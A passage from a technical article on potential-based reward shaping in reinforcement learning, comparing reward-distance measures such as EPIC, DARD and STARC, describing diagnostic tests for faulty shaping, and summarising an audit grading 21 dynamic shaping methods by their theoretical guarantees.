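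*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises a similar objection, that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike their training data, where the rewards are inaccurate. It proposes DARD instead, which draws next states from the environment's transition probabilities.

In its original experiments, EPIC found zero distance between equivalent rewards that two simpler measures treated as different. The EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one also predicted the return of agents trained on the learned reward, even in new environments. The EPIC paper also proves a bound on the return lost by optimizing the wrong reward. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object that this bound covers only optimal policies, and they show that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst-case loss as they define it.

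Their own family of measures, STARC, gives both. One version picks any policy π, calculates its value function V under the reward in question and converts the reward to

E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')],

where S' now follows the environment's transition probabilities. In the three-state example, let π be the policy that goes straight to the goal. The converted task reward is −0.19 for stepping back from B and 0 for the other moves. With correct shaping it stays the same. With the discount omitted, it becomes +0.09 for stepping back. STARC divides each converted reward by its size, which leaves −1 and +1, the largest possible distance. The two rewards do in fact rank all policies in opposite orders. A task with more choices would usually give something in between.

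In the STARC paper's experiments, STARC distances tracked the worst-case loss much more closely than EPIC or DARD did. But calculating them requires the environment's dynamics and an estimate of V, and the theory assumes finitely many states and actions. The distance is zero only if two rewards rank all policies identically, so it will also be positive for a bonus that changes the ranking but not the optimum. All of these measures compare fixed reward functions, so they can't detect mistakes in handling changing potentials, replay buffers or time limits.

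### Harmless residuals

A nonzero residual does not always change what the agent should do. In their earlier work on invariance, Skalse and colleagues describe S'-redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's expected reward. For example, if an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and a program adds 1 to the reward for the first and subtracts 1 for the second, the action's value stays the same. Independent errors in a language model's scores are harmless for the same reason.

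The designer should therefore average the residuals for each state and action before judging them. STARC does this automatically, while EPIC and DARD do not. But an average of zero is a weaker assurance than the difference form, because the average depends on the environment's transition probabilities. If the first state's probability rises to 80%, the same two amounts average 0.6 and may make the action too attractive.

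The only reward changes that preserve the whole ranking of policies in a given environment are S'-redistribution, potential shaping and multiplication by a positive constant, alone or combined. Other changes preserve only the optimal policies, but recognizing them requires solving the task.

### Solving a small problem exactly

On a small version of the task, a program can compute the optimal action values with and without shaping and compare the best actions in every state. Unlike the earlier tests, this comparison shows whether a residual is harmful. In the three-state example without the discount, going to the goal from B is worth −1 and stepping back is worth −0.53, so the best action has changed.

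The result depends on the task reward. The missing discount changes the optimal policy only if the goal is worth less than about 1.47, so a test with a goal reward of 10 would not detect it. A stricter test sets the task reward to zero everywhere. All policies then have the same task return, so with valid shaping every action in a state must be worth −Φ(s), and any difference between actions comes from the shaping term. Without the discount, stepping back from B is worth −0.53 and going to the goal is worth −2, so this test detects the fault regardless of the goal reward used later.

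An exact solution bypasses the learning algorithm, so it can't reveal a mismatched time limit, outdated potentials in a replay buffer or a missing correction for action-dependent advice. The designer can look for these faults by training the real agent on the same small problem, with its original task reward, and comparing the result with the known optimum.

### Task reward, frozen potentials and training without shaping

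In larger tasks nobody knows the optimum, but a program can still measure the agent's task return separately throughout training. With a fixed potential that is zero at terminal states, the shaped return minus the task return equals −Φ(s₀) in every complete episode, so for a fixed starting state it should stay constant as the agent learns. If the shaping term omits the discount, the difference for an agent starting in A is −0.8 when it goes straight to the goal and rises to 0.53 as it learns to loop.

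The task return should be discounted so that it reveals detours such as the one to the milestone in A. Even a high return doesn't prove that the agent has found the best policy. Comparing the agent with one trained without shaping helps only if the unshaped agent can learn the task.

Bahrpeyma also recommends a run in which the shaping term stops changing, to separate the benefit of its content from the benefit of updating it. This run can also help diagnose a fault. Once the potential is fixed, the 1999 theorem applies to new experience, so if task return then improves, the updates may have been hindering the agent's learning.

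Another check is to finish training with shaping switched off. If the task return rises, shaping may have kept the agent at a worse policy. This check only works if the agent keeps exploring. Suppose an agent in the three-state example has learned to loop because of the missing discount, and its values in B are −1 for going to the goal and −0.53 for stepping back. After shaping ends, the value of stepping back moves toward 0, the true value of looping. The value of going to the goal stays at −1 until the agent tries it, so an agent that always takes the highest-valued action will keep stepping back.

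A fall in the task return after shaping stops is also hard to interpret, because it can happen even when the shaping was valid. Valid shaping leaves the learner's values too low by Φ(s). If the values are stored in a table, the program can correct them by adding Φ(s) to every entry. A neural network has to relearn the difference, and the agent may perform worse in the meantime.

### Why a good learning curve proves little

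A method that has completely lost the guarantee can still converge to the right policy when the advice is good, because the behavior that earns the most advice also solves the task. Suppose an expert in the three-state example gives the agent a plain bonus of 0.5 for moving from B to G. Finishing is worth 1.5 and looping is worth 0, so the agent learns the right policy, probably sooner than without the bonus. Giving the bonus for moving from B to A instead reveals that it is unsafe, because looping is then worth 0.5/0.19, or about 2.6, and the agent never finishes.

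A similar failure in dynamic potential-based advice went unnoticed until Behboudian and colleagues tried bad advice. They had first repeated the method's tests with good advice, using 50 runs in the grid world and 30 in their version of Cart Pole. In both, the flawed method learned faster than an agent without advice.

Random errors in bad advice may average out, so a better test is to use advice that rewards the agent for something it can repeat instead of finishing the task, and by enough to outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. Training also has to last long enough, because a valid but misleading potential can slow the agent down at first, as in Müller and Kudenko's test with reversed labels. A small problem with a known optimum makes it easier to tell slow learning from a changed goal.

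Bahrpeyma recommends at least one experiment with a deliberately misleading signal, and comparisons with both an unshaped agent and the best available fixed potential. Without the comparison to a fixed potential, a good learning curve can't show that a changing potential was necessary. The choice of task also matters, because researchers often create a sparse task by removing the frequent rewards from an existing benchmark, and the smooth structure that remains may make a useful potential unusually easy to learn.

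### An audit of published guarantees

Bahrpeyma also graded 21 published methods in a table by the strongest guarantee that still holds for each. All of them add a changing shaping term to the task reward.

| Grade | Basis for the method | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Proof that the optimal policies, or equilibria, stay exactly the same | 6 | PBIM |
| G2 | Proof that the agent recovers the exact solution in the limit | 1 | Prior beliefs about rewards that fade with experience |
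| G3 | Another formal result, such as approximate optimality | 4 | BAMDP shaping in ordinary reinforcement learning |
| G4 | No such proof, but measured performance guides the shaping | 5 | Learned weights for a supplied shaping term |
| G5 | Mainly experiments | 6 | Novelty bonuses such as RND |

The numbers add up to 22 because BAMDP shaping counts twice, under G1 for meta-learning and under G3 otherwise. The table leaves out methods that replace the task reward, such as Eureka, because there is no separate task reward whose optimal policies they could preserve. It also leaves out fixed potentials over an enlarged state, such as those based on subgoals, because the 1999 theorem covers them directly.

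The audit downgraded one claim, moving dynamic potential-based advice from G1 to G5. The false claim went uncorrected for five years, during which Suay and colleagues built on the method.

Bahrpeyma could not verify two other claims of exact invariance and left both methods out of the counts. One is generalized reward matching, which had not been peer reviewed, though Bahrpeyma reports no error in its proof. The other is Müller and Kudenko's method for vision-language models, which Bahrpeyma excluded because of the open question about its replay buffer.

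Six of the 21 methods use the agent's measured performance to choose or adjust the shaping term. None has a G1 grade; five have G4 and one has G3. These methods can detect that a shaping term is harmful, but they don't restrict their search to potential differences. Bahrpeyma emphasizes that a method can do both. For example, a program could train agents with several potentials, always in the difference form, and keep the potential that led to the highest task return. A poor choice would then waste training time but leave the optimal policies unchanged.

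A G1 grade applies to the mathematical construction, not to the learning algorithm or the code. For example, Adamczyk and colleagues' bootstrapped shaping has a G1 grade, although their proof doesn't cover the settings that worked best in their Atari experiments.

Bahrpeyma did not check any method's code or which of the recommended tests the published experiments included. He or she found papers by following citations from a few foundational works, without fixed search terms, a second person to check the selection or a record of the papers left out. Bahrpeyma may therefore have missed a published method that selects potentials by task return and preserves the optimum exactly.
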